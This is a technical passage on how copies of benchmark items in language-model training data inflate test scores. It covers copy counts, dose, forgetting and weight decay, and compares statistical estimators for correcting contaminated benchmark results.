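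The decline may not begin straight away. With the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data, 12 copies raised the score by 15 points, slightly less than with twice as much data. The difference could be noise, or a model with very little training may be worse at using the copies.

One way to describe the dilution is by dose, the share of all training tokens made up of benchmark text:

dose = benchmark tokens the model trains on ÷ all tokens the model trains on

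In an example from Bordt and colleagues, inserting 10,000 questions once into the training data of their 774-million-parameter model adds about 0.5 million tokens to a run of 15.5 billion, or about 0.003% of the total.

Increasing the training data from 2 to 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount leaves the count at 12 copies but divides the dose, or copies per token, by 7.5. If only the dose mattered, 12 copies in the longer run would have the same effect as 1.6 copies in the shorter one. Four copies in 7 billion tokens raised the score of a model this size by a little over 1 point per copy, so 1.6 copies might add about 2 points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain that small, so the result is consistent with dilution and doesn't show that the effect was zero.

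Wei and colleagues found dilution in much larger models. They inserted the same 79.9 million tokens of test items and other text into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, where the insertions made up 0.08% and 0.016% of the total. On nearly all their tasks, additional copies increased memorization less when the corpus was larger.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training can lower or raise the loss on test items, depending on the number of copies. They trained models contaminated with MATH on up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, using new text throughout. Longer training lowered the loss when there were few copies, because the models were getting better at predicting text in general, but raised it when there were many, because the models were losing what they had memorized. The two effects balanced at 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter model and at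 a single copy in the 93-million-parameter model.

The dose at which extra training starts to do more harm than good to the loss on the test was very different in the two models. At the Chinchilla-optimal length, 32 copies of MATH are about 6.6% of the smaller model's training data, while one copy is about 0.08% of the larger model's.

### Forgetting

Dilution works at least partly through forgetting. Training on a copy raises the probability the model assigns to its text, but training on other text gradually reverses the increase. If half of a copy's effect disappears with every billion tokens of further training, twelve copies spread over 5 billion tokens are about 0.4 billion apart, and their effects add up to almost four times the effect of one fresh copy. Spread over 37 billion tokens, they are about 3 billion apart, and the total is only about 1.1 times the effect of one.

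To measure forgetting directly, Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on one Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, inserted copies of the questions during the second such amount, and then returned to clean text. After one more Chinchilla-optimal amount, even questions with only four copies still had inflated scores. After five such amounts, the gain had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies.

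The effect of contamination disappeared only when the later training text was new. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens after the contaminated stretch, forgetting levelled off before the effect reached zero. A developer who makes many passes over a small corpus therefore can't count on further training to remove the effect.

A larger model also lost most of the accuracy it gained from duplicated questions. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of every question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 17 points. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. WinoGrande and ARC-Easy scores were no longer measurably inflated, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still about 2 points too high.

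The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo forgot faster than the larger model, losing 96% of a 15-point gain in 1% of its remaining training. The two forgetting curves nearly match if the larger model gets 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of the models' parameter counts. If that pattern holds more widely, a model ten times as large would need ten times as much new text to forget the same copies.

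### Early, late and evenly spread copies

If models forget, early copies should matter least. Wei and colleagues tested this with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting text during only one part of training. The final model had not memorized text inserted in the first quarter. Text inserted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run.

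Early copies also had the smallest lasting effect in the translation experiment, although their immediate effect was the largest. In one case, 100 early copies raised the larger model's score by about 70 BLEU points, but this gain shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest that the initial gain was so large because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is higher early in training.

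The experiments disagree about whether late copies have more effect than evenly spread ones. Kocyigit and colleagues found the most lasting inflation when they spread copies between 30% and 90% of the way through training, even compared with inserting them all at about 90%. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread most evenly, and suggest that spacing helps a model remember. A simple model of forgetting, like the one with the one-billion-token half-life, would predict that the latest copies have the most effect.

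Hubble's result may differ because its last quarter ran to the end of training, leaving no time to forget, whereas in the translation experiment training continued after the late copies. In all three experiments, early copies had the least lasting effect, so two items with the same exposure count can affect the final score differently.

### Weight decay

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each update. It prevents the parameters from growing too large, but it also shrinks whatever earlier updates added to them. The share of an update that survives n later steps is

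w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

where λ is the weight decay setting and γ is the learning rate at each step. If λ is 0.1 and the learning rate stays at 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of what is left. Half of the original update survives after about 23,000 steps, and 5% after 100,000.

Bordt and colleagues continued training a contaminated model with four weight decay settings. The model forgot faster at higher settings, and in every case the inflation disappeared faster than the formula predicts. Models also forget without any weight decay, presumably because later updates change the same parameters in other directions.

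The formula requires only the training settings, so researchers can apply it to models that are too expensive to retrain. Bordt and colleagues use it to estimate that, by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. For Llama 3, they had to assume the weight decay setting. The formula also leaves out the influence that an early update can have on all the later ones.

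These estimates are a reason to discount only the copies seen early in training. If an item has 20 copies spread evenly through Llama 3's training, about two fall in the first 10%, and the other 18 could still affect the score.

### Copies in later training stages

When copies appear in the shorter stages after the main training run, their effect has little time to fade, and they can make up a large share of a small dataset.

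Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, included three copies of questions from six science and mathematics benchmarks in a fine-tuning dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this dataset averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for the same model fine-tuned without the benchmark questions. Their default fine-tuning makes five passes over the data, so three copies probably meant about 15 exposures to each question. Benchmark questions made up 1,866 of the 11,866 examples (16%) in their main contaminated dataset.

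Each copy also came with a worked solution generated by a stronger model, so the model may have learned some useful methods as well as answers. The gain can't be compared directly with the effect of three copies in a web crawl. A single total for all stages would count both kinds of copies equally, so it makes sense to count copies separately for each stage.

*Olmo 3* describes an experiment at a stage between the main training run and fine-tuning. Its developers trained two versions of the model on 100 billion tokens of selected data, one with benchmark text removed and one with it left in. Removing the text lowered some scores substantially, including those on the reading benchmarks DROP and SQuAD. Other scores did not change, including those on a set of LeetCode programming problems, where the model scored almost zero either way, and on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, where it was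 already at its ceiling. Some of the drops may come from losing legitimate training material, since the filter also removed the benchmarks' own training questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP.

Later training can also bring back an effect that seemed to have gone. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens, inserting five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP, near the start. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups further on the benchmarks' separate training questions, and the contaminated models again scored higher, usually by more than 2 points.

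A 2-point gap on GSM8K's 1,319 items could be chance for any one model, and each model had only one training run. But the gap appeared in nearly every comparison, which makes the overall evidence stronger. Equal scores after the main run therefore don't prove that a model has lost the information.

The type of further training mattered too. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the tests they had seen. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on similar tests they had not seen. Some of that gain looks like real improvement rather than inflation.

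Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can instead overwrite memorized items. When they fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, loss on the test problems fell in models with fewer than ten copies but rose in models with more than ten. The two results are compatible because a lightly contaminated model has little memorized text to lose and may learn to use what it remembers, while a heavily contaminated one can lose part of a word-for-word solution.

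### Dose and copy count

In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why contamination has large effects in some experiments and almost none in others. They propose that how much a model memorizes a test set depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorizing the test set would reduce the overall training loss). They relate the benchmark score to the dose of contamination, with a different response for each model size, much as a pharmacologist relates a drug's effect to the dose and the patient's weight.

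If memorization lowers the loss on benchmark text by 3 per token, and that text makes up 1% of the training tokens, the average training loss falls by 0.03. If the text makes up only 0.003%, the average falls by 0.00009, so nearly all of the possible improvement would come from learning other text.

Predicting the score requires knowing the model size as well as the dose. The table applies the figure of 0.5 million tokens per 10,000 questions to the Chinchilla-optimal models that Bordt and colleagues trained.

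| Model size | Training tokens | Dose from four copies of 10,000 questions | Gain from four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 0.08% | 5.9 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 0.03% | 11.0 points |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 0.013% | 15.6 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 0.006% | 15.6 points |

The dose falls by a factor of 13 from the first row to the last, yet the gain more than doubles. Doubling the size does not always make up for halving the dose. If it did, all four gains would be about the same, but only the last two are.

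Replacing the copy count with dose would also lose information. Ten thousand questions with one copy each have about the same dose as 100 questions with 100 copies each, but they can inflate the score by different amounts. Dose isn't comparable across kinds of test either. In models with about 350 million parameters, ten copies of MATH were a larger dose than four copies of the multiple-choice questions but had far less effect on the score. Dose also ignores timing, so 100 early copies count the same as 100 late ones.

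Dose, the number of copies divided by the number of training tokens, is useful for comparing models. Ten copies in 100 billion tokens is a much larger dose than ten in 15 trillion. Readers can make this comparison if developers publish copy counts along with the length of the training run and the size of the model. Within a single run, every item's count is divided by the same number of tokens, so adjusting for dose can't show which items the model is more likely to remember.

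### The largest models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the largest ones in use. Bordt and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and tested forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter model. They say further experiments are needed on larger models. Hubble's largest model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Llama 3 405B has about 50 times as many parameters and was trained on about 30 times as many tokens.

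Contamination can still matter in such long training runs, because the largest models are not always heavily overtrained. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 94 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its 8-billion-parameter version, but less than twice the optimal amount for its 405-billion-parameter version. At twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount, 12 copies still raised the small model's score by 18 points. The same item in the same corpus could therefore have no effect on the smallest Llama 3 model and a measurable effect on the largest.

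Forgetting might also be slow at that size. OLMo-7B took roughly 100 billion tokens to lose 87% of its gain. If the number of tokens needed keeps rising in proportion to model size, Llama 3 405B would need about 6 trillion, or 40% of its training run, though this estimate extrapolates very far from two small models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence that current models don't forget everything. Its tests count an item as leaked only if a model generates the complete question and reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did this for 9.1% of the HumanEval coding problems and Hy3-preview-Base for 6.7%. Given one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then continued through the next problems in their published order. The number of copies each model was trained on is unknown, so these results can't show how many copies such models need to remember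 an item.

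## What a yes-or-no label does to the inflation estimate

A presence label ignores copy counts, but this doesn't necessarily make the estimate of total inflation wrong. Suppose a share f(k) of a benchmark's items have k copies in the training data. Let g(k) be their average gain, meaning the model's accuracy on them minus the accuracy it would have had without any copies. Then

inflation = f(1)g(1) + f(2)g(2) + f(3)g(3) + …

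Items with no copies add nothing, as long as copies of other items don't help the model answer them.

EPG gives the same total if the developer has found every contaminated item and if, without contamination, the model's accuracy would have been the same, a, for every copy count.

1. Accuracy on the clean subset is a, because none of those items has a copy.
2. Accuracy on the whole benchmark is a + inflation, because each contaminated item adds its own gain.
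3. EPG is the difference, (a + inflation) − a = inflation.

The labels omit how many copies of each item the model saw, but those copies have already affected its answers. EPG therefore measures the total gain correctly but doesn't show which items it came from. Dividing EPG by the share of flagged items gives the average gain per flagged item, which may be far from the gain on any particular one.

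### An example with 1,000 items

The accuracies below are rounded multiple-choice results from the 774-million-parameter model that Bordt and colleagues trained. The exception is the 3-point gain from a single copy, which is their upper estimate.

| Copies | Items | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Contribution to inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 52% | 3 | 0.9 |
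| 12 | 80 | 81% | 32 | 2.6 |
| 144 | 20 | 96% | 47 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **53.4%** | | **4.4** |

The clean subset scores 49%, so the EPG is 53.4 − 49 = 4.4 points, which is correct. The model gets 240 of the 400 flagged items right, or 60%, so the average gain on a flagged item is 11 points. No item in the table has a gain close to that, since the true gains are 3, 32 and 47 points.

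The 100 items with 12 or more copies make up a tenth of the benchmark but cause about 80% of the inflation. If a single copy added only 1 point, their share would be 92%.

### Applying the average to another benchmark

The average gain is misleading if a developer applies it to a benchmark with different copy counts. Suppose 40% of the items in a second benchmark are also copied, but only once each. Multiplying the flagged share by the 11-point average gives an estimate of 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 points of inflation, but the true inflation is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. If each copied item had 12 copies instead, the estimate would still be 4.4 points, but the true inflation would be 12.8.

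The share of contaminated items alone is therefore a poor predictor of inflation. All three benchmarks have a contamination rate of 40%, but their inflation differs by a factor of more than ten.

### Contaminated items in the clean subset

EPG is also wrong if some contaminated items end up in the clean subset. They raise its accuracy by their average gain, so

EPG = inflation − average gain of all items labelled clean

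The table applies four labelling rules to the 1,000 items.

| Labelling rule | Items flagged | Accuracy on clean subset | EPG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every item with a copy | 400 | 49% | 4.4 |
| Minimum count of 2 | 100 | 50% | 3.4 |
| Miss half the items at each copy count | 200 | 51.75% | 1.65 |
| Frequency ceiling of 10 | 300 | 54% | −0.6 |

A minimum count of 2 moves the 300 single-copy items into the clean subset and reduces the estimate by one point. Singh and colleagues found a similar fall when they raised the minimum count. Yet the gap between flagged and clean items grows from 11 points to 34, because the remaining flagged items have the largest gains. A developer who picks the rule with the largest EPG would therefore reject the rule that best isolates the badly affected items.

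Missing half of the contaminated items reduces the inflation estimate by more than half. The missed items are not counted as contaminated, and they also raise the accuracy that the developer subtracts.

The frequency ceiling distorts the estimate most. It puts all 100 heavily copied items in the clean subset, which makes the EPG negative, as though contamination had lowered the score.

### Significance tests

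An estimate can be correct and still fail a significance test, partly because single-copy items add noise without adding much gain. To allow for noise, Singh and colleagues divide EPG by a standard error:

z = EPG ÷ (σ/√N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores across the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is 49.9 points and N is 600, so the standard error is 2.0 points and z is 2.2, slightly above the usual cutoff of about 2.

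This standard error is too large, because it treats the clean subset as a separate sample when it is part of the benchmark. Much of the noise is the same in both accuracies and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the labels had nothing to do with accuracy, the standard error of EPG would be about

(σ/√N) × √(1 − N/M)

where M is the total number of items. For the example this gives 1.3 points, and z rises to 3.4.

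A smaller benchmark of 250 items with the same proportions would have 150 clean items, 75 with one copy and 25 with 12 or more.

| Items flagged | EPG (points) | Corrected standard error | z | z with Singh's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 with a copy | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Only the 25 with 12 or more | 3.4 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

With the corrected standard error, the 25 heavily copied items show a clear effect when they are the only ones flagged. Flagging the 75 single-copy items too makes the result insignificant, although all 100 items are contaminated. With the larger standard error, neither result is significant.

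*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, a 2025 paper on models that process speech and text, avoids the problem by simulation, comparing accuracy on the clean items with the accuracies that result from removing items at random. On one test, the clean accuracy for one training mix was significantly lower than random removal would explain, but the paper concludes overall that contamination had no major effect. Random removal measures noise better, but it can't separate strongly affected items from weakly affected ones if the label groups them together.

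### Items of unequal difficulty

So far, the example has assumed that the model would have done equally well on every group of items without contamination. If it would not have, EPG becomes

EPG = inflation + flagged share × difficulty gap

where the difficulty gap is the accuracy the flagged items would have had without copies, minus the accuracy of the clean items. A positive gap means the flagged items are easier.

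This example uses the original 1,000 items, with the same accuracy at each copy count, but changes what the model would have scored on the 100 heavily copied items without contamination.

| Accuracy on heavily copied items without contamination | Gain from 12 copies | Gain from 144 copies | True inflation | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (easier) | 12 | 27 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 49% (equally hard) | 32 | 47 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
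| 29% (harder) | 52 | 67 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The developer observes the same results in all three cases. EPG is too high by 2 points if the heavily copied items are easier and too low by 2 points if they are harder. Copy counts don't help the developer distinguish the cases, because accuracy rises from 49% to 96% with the number of copies in all three. Part of that rise could come from people copying easy questions more often.

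*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer people circulate them. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) gives an extreme example. It identifies 16 contaminated test samples, 32% of the test set. Thirteen of them are short medical instructions, such as the German for "be drunk", that occur dozens of times in the training data. In a simulated test, one model's BLEU score was 40.2 with only clean samples and 77.9 with only contaminated ones. Some of that gap probably comes from the instructions being short and formulaic, but the comparison can't show how much.

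Contaminated items can also cover an unrepresentative mix of subjects. *WinoWhat* (2025) sorts WinoGrande items by the kind of common sense they require and reports that the contaminated ones are a skewed sample of the whole set.

Difficulty can also affect the size of the gain. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. The success rates of the ten leading submissions then fell by more than 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on quicker ones. The paper concludes that models rely more on memorization for harder bugs. However, these are relative changes, which look larger when the starting score is low. An 8-point fall is a relative drop of 20% from a starting score of 40%, but only 9% from a starting score of 90%.

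Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. They used the contaminated and uncontaminated 8-billion-parameter Hubble models, so they knew the true score. They built simulated 500-item tests from MMLU in which 30% of the items appeared 64 or 256 times in the contaminated model's training data. They chose those items either at random or from the ones that were easy, medium or hard for the uncontaminated model.

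The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when a developer makes no correction and when the developer subtracts the EPG.

| Contaminated items | No correction | Subtracting EPG |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| Medium | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Hard | 29.2 | 15.3 |

With easy items, contamination hardly changed the score, because the model would have answered nearly all of them correctly anyway. Subtracting the EPG therefore makes the corrected score about 15 points too low. With hard items, contamination raised the score by almost the full 30 points possible, so the corrected score is still about 15 points too high. In both cases the contaminated model gets nearly all the contaminated items right, so its results look much the same, even though the true scores differ by almost 30 points.

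These labels came from the probabilities the model assigned to each item's text, not from a search of the corpus. For the easy, medium and hard cases, the rule flagged about 32% of the items, close to the true 30%, so the large errors probably come mostly from difficulty rather than the number of items flagged. But 64 or 256 copies is a lot, and few real benchmarks are likely to have such a strong link between copying and difficulty.

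### High contamination rates with small gains

Several published analyses flag a large share of a benchmark but find little gain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports both large and small gains from the same training corpus. The last column below is the 405-billion-parameter model's EPG divided by the flagged share, which gives the accuracy gap between flagged and clean items.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | EPG for 8B, 70B and 405B models (points) | Gap for 405B model (points) |
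|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8, 14.8, 14.3 | 16.8 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5, 7.9, 8.1 | 14.7 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 63% | 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0, 0.1, 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 52% | 1.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.5 |

Meta chose its thresholds to maximize EPG, so poor thresholds are unlikely to explain the small gains.

Low copy counts could explain them. If every flagged item in Natural Questions had one copy worth 3 points, the EPG would be 0.52 × 3 = 1.6 points, the same as for the smallest model. Counts this low are plausible for some benchmarks. When Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, the benchmark questions that had high-overlap matches usually had fewer than ten. But Llama 3's corpus is about 150 times as large, and Meta did not publish copy counts, so nobody outside the company can check this explanation.

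For other benchmarks, one better explanation is that many flagged items may have no real copies. Singh and colleagues could flag up to about 90% of the items in GSM8K, MATH and MBPP by matching them against the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, but found no significant gain for those models. *Infini-gram mini* reports that GSM8K is very clean in the Pile. The flagged items probably matched on phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of", which Singh and colleagues give as an example of meaningless overlap.

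In other cases the corpus contains part of an item but not its answer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) studied tests in which a model judges how the meanings of two sentences are related. They flagged large parts of three such benchmarks, MNLI, SNLI and αNLI, as contaminated, but found that this contamination had virtually no effect on the scores. They suspect that the matches came from the first sentence of each pair, which the benchmarks' creators had taken from public datasets. A model couldn't learn the answer from that sentence alone, even if the corpus contained 200 copies of it.

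The copies may also have the wrong format. *Olmo 3* reports finding all of GSM8K in the data for one training stage, yet the model scored better when the developers removed it. The report cites the developers of another open model, Marin 32B, who saw the same pattern and attributed it to the leaked items being formatted differently from the test. A low copy count could explain a small gain, but not why removing the copies would help.

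Some tests are too small to show a gain. Singh and colleagues flagged up to about half of COPA, a 100-item test of cause and effect, and found no significant EPG. With 50 items in the clean subset and a model that gets 85% of the test right, their standard error is about 5 points, so only an EPG of about 10 points would be significant. That requires a 20-point gap between flagged and clean items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* similarly objects that a null result from any performance-gap method means little unless the researchers know how much contamination the method could have detected.

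A very small clean subset can also produce a large EPG by chance. When Madaan and colleagues used the lowest threshold on a fourth benchmark, ANLI, they flagged nearly every item and the EPG rose sharply. They attributed this to how few items were left in the clean subset.

Copy counts alone can't explain a negative estimated performance gain (EPG) unless extra copies lower accuracy. On WorldSense, a reasoning benchmark, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 73% of items as contaminated and estimates gains of −3.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, −0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 3.9 for the largest. All three models had the same flagged items. The smallest model's negative estimate could come from noise, missed copies in the clean subset or flagged items that are harder for that model.

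## Estimating and reporting inflation with counts

A developer who only wants to keep benchmark text out of training can check whether it is present without counting how often it occurs. The Reflection Team used a presence rule for its post-training data, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The team compared each new sample with a shared collection that included evaluation items, and excluded exact copies and near-copies. It measured similarity by dividing the number of 7-character sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either. The threshold for duplicates was 0.95 between training samples and 0.80 when the pair included an evaluation item.

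Suppose a sample and another text each contain 200 distinct sequences and differ in one character in the middle. They share 193 of the 207 distinct sequences found in either text and score 0.93, so the rule excludes the sample only if the other text is a test item.

The leak percentage in *MixtureVitae* also records presence, as the share of a benchmark's distinct 13-grams that occur at least once in the dataset. This is a reasonable measure of how much test text a dataset contains, but it can't show how much the text will raise scores. Counts let a developer see which items the inflation comes from and how certain each part of the estimate is.

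### Grouping items by exposure count

The procedure has six steps:

1. Work out each item's exposure count, keeping later training stages separate.
2. Sort the items into groups, such as 0, 1, 2 to 7, 8 to 31, and 32 or more exposures.
3. Estimate what the model would have scored on each group without contamination, using items of similar difficulty that have no exposures. The group's gain is its actual accuracy minus this estimate.
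4. Fit a curve to the gains that rises with exposure and then levels off.
5. Multiply each group's gain by its share of the benchmark, and add up the results.
6. Resample the items many times and repeat steps 3 to 5 to get an interval.

Step 1 needs the number of training passes as well as the number of copies. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) compares models that grade image captions, including some that had trained on samples from the test. The advantage of those models on the samples they had seen, measured by agreement with human ratings, grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points over successive passes, although the number of copies stayed the same. On the other samples, all the models stayed within half a point of each other.

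For step 3, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) suggests rating each item's difficulty by the share of a panel of reference models that answers it correctly. The panel models should predate the benchmark or have clean training data. Suppose the items with no exposures are half easy and half hard, and the model gets 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, or 55% overall. Of the items with four exposures each, 70% are easy, and the model gets 77% of the group right. That is 22 points higher than its accuracy on the items with no exposures. But without any copies the model would have scored 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65% on this mix, so the gain from exposure is 12 points.

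Braun acknowledges that the panel may itself be contaminated. Copied items would then look easier than they are, and the estimated gain would probably be too small.

### Choosing a curve

One suitable form for step 4 is

g(m) = γ(1 − exp(−βm))

where m is the exposure count, γ is the largest possible gain, and β sets how quickly the gain approaches it. Braun proposes this curve for a different quantity, which is how well a simple classifier can recognize training items from a model's internal activations. It also happens to describe accuracy well in at least one case. The table compares the multiple-choice gains that Bordt and colleagues measured for their 774-million-parameter model with a curve that has γ = 47 points and β = 0.1.

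| Copies | Measured gain (points) | Gain from the curve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| 12 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| 32 or 36 | 43.8 | 45.1 or 45.7 |
| 144 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

However, this form always gives the first exposure the largest effect. Here it predicts 4.5 points for a single copy, but Bordt and colleagues put the effect at no more than about three.

It would fit the MATH scores from Schaeffer and colleagues much worse, because they hardly rose before the jump near 100 copies. An S-shaped curve suits that pattern better, for example

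g(m) = γmʰ ÷ (mʰ + cʰ)

where c is the count that produces half the maximum gain and h sets the steepness. With c = 40 and h = 3, the gain is 1.5% of its maximum at 10 copies and 94% at 100. A developer should therefore look at the gains for each group before choosing a form.

Braun also wants to use the curve in reverse. A researcher would train calibration models on items repeated 0 to 32 times, fit the curve, and find which exposure counts are consistent with another model's signal. Braun calls this the effective exposure.

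We can do the same with the accuracy curve above. A gain of 20 points, with an interval of 15 to 25, corresponds to an effective exposure of 5.5, with a range of about 4 to 8. The estimate is much less precise near the ceiling, where a gain between 43 and 47 points could come from any count above about 25.

Nobody has shown that effective exposure works for Braun's signal. The calibration values in the paper are invented to show the format, and the classifier found no contamination in deliberately contaminated models at either copy count tested. Braun calls applying the fitted curve to another model "the weakest link in the procedure" and recommends reporting effective exposure only when the calibration models come from the same family.

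The multiple-choice experiments support that warning. The curve in the table predicts a gain of 15.5 points from four copies, but the newer model in *Train Once, Answer All* gained only about 1 point.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 equally hard items had no copies. The next table adds approximate 95% margins of error for the other 400, assuming one pass over the data.

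| Exposures | Items | Gain (points) | Contribution to inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 0.9 ± 2.1 |
| 12 | 80 | 32 | 2.6 ± 0.8 |
| 144 | 20 | 47 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| **Total** | **400** | | **4.4 ± 2.4** |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the items with a single exposure. Without them, the estimate is 3.5 ± 0.8 points. The developer has to leave these items out of the sum but must not move them into the clean group.

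Using the curve to predict the single-copy gain from the larger groups could reduce the noise, but the result would then depend on the curve's shape. The exponential curve above would give a total of 4.9 points.

These margins cover only the choice of items, not differences between training runs, which can be large. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four small models on leaked questions four times each, and the gain on those questions varied by 8 or 9 points between runs of the same model.

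### Spiking the training data

Copies that a developer finds in a corpus are not randomly distributed, so the developer has to adjust for difficulty. Wei and colleagues, in their 2026 work on correcting scores, propose that developers also insert some copies themselves. They call this spiking:

1. Before training, choose some test items at random, insert them at known rates, and keep other items out.
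2. After training, give every item a memorization score based on the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.
3. Use the items with known status to convert the scores into probabilities of contamination.
4. Use those probabilities to correct the score on the rest of the benchmark.

Min-K%++, one of the better memorization scores, averages the log-probabilities of an item's least probable tokens after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each position. Memorized text should contain fewer tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Step 3 uses Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve.

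Let yᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the estimated probability that the item is contaminated, and let n be the number of items. The naive estimator makes no correction:

naive = Σyᵢ ÷ n

The reweighted estimator gives less weight to items that are probably contaminated:

reweighted = Σ(1 − pᵢ)yᵢ ÷ Σ(1 − pᵢ)

The other two estimators also need qᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. Wei and colleagues estimate it from another language model's confidence in the right answer. The imputation estimator uses only these predictions:

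imputation = Σqᵢ ÷ n

The combined estimator relies on the prediction for items that are probably contaminated and on the actual result for the rest:

combined = Σ[pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ] ÷ n

Take an invented test with four items:

| Item | Result (y) | Chance of contamination (p) | Chance of a right answer without it (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right (1) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | Right (1) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
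| C | Wrong (0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | Right (1) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The naive score is 75%. Reweighting lowers it to 1.5 ÷ 2.4 = 62.5%, mostly because item A now has very little weight. Imputation gives 55%, and the combined estimator gives 56%.

### How well the corrections work

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on the Hubble models. They first measured how often a contaminated item has a higher memorization score than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For MMLU with Min-K%++, this was 0.56 for items with one copy, 0.79 for items with 16, and 1.00 for items with 64 or 256. Most items with one copy therefore can't be identified from their scores, but heavily copied items can be identified almost without error.

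The next table shows the typical error, in percentage points, on the simulated MMLU tests described earlier and on versions with fewer copies.

| Contaminated items | Naive | Reweighted | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
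| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

With one copy, there is little inflation to correct, and the corrections hardly help. At higher counts, the combined estimator works very well if the contaminated items are a random selection. If they are the hard items, reweighting removes hard items from the average and is still off by 22 points. Imputation does best in that case because it replaces the inflated results, though its error is still large, at 10.5 points. Even with random contamination, the combined estimator isn't always the most accurate. On PopQA with 64 or 256 copies, its error was 9.1 points, compared with 1.4 for imputation.

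The predictor estimates only whether an item is contaminated, so its calibration treats one copy and 256 copies alike. This may explain why reweighting is still off by 6.4 points on randomly chosen items that the scores separate perfectly. Single-copy items are labeled "contaminated" but look almost the same as clean ones, which flattens the logistic curve and leaves heavily copied items with too much weight.

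Ten spiked items are enough to calibrate the contamination probabilities, but the correctness predictions need several hundred clean examples. The spiked text can come from outside the benchmark. A related memorization score, calibrated on Wikipedia passages, reduced the error of reweighting on heavily contaminated MMLU tests from 13.1 points to 5.5, almost as much as calibration on MMLU itself. At 16 copies, however, the Wikipedia calibration slightly increased the error.

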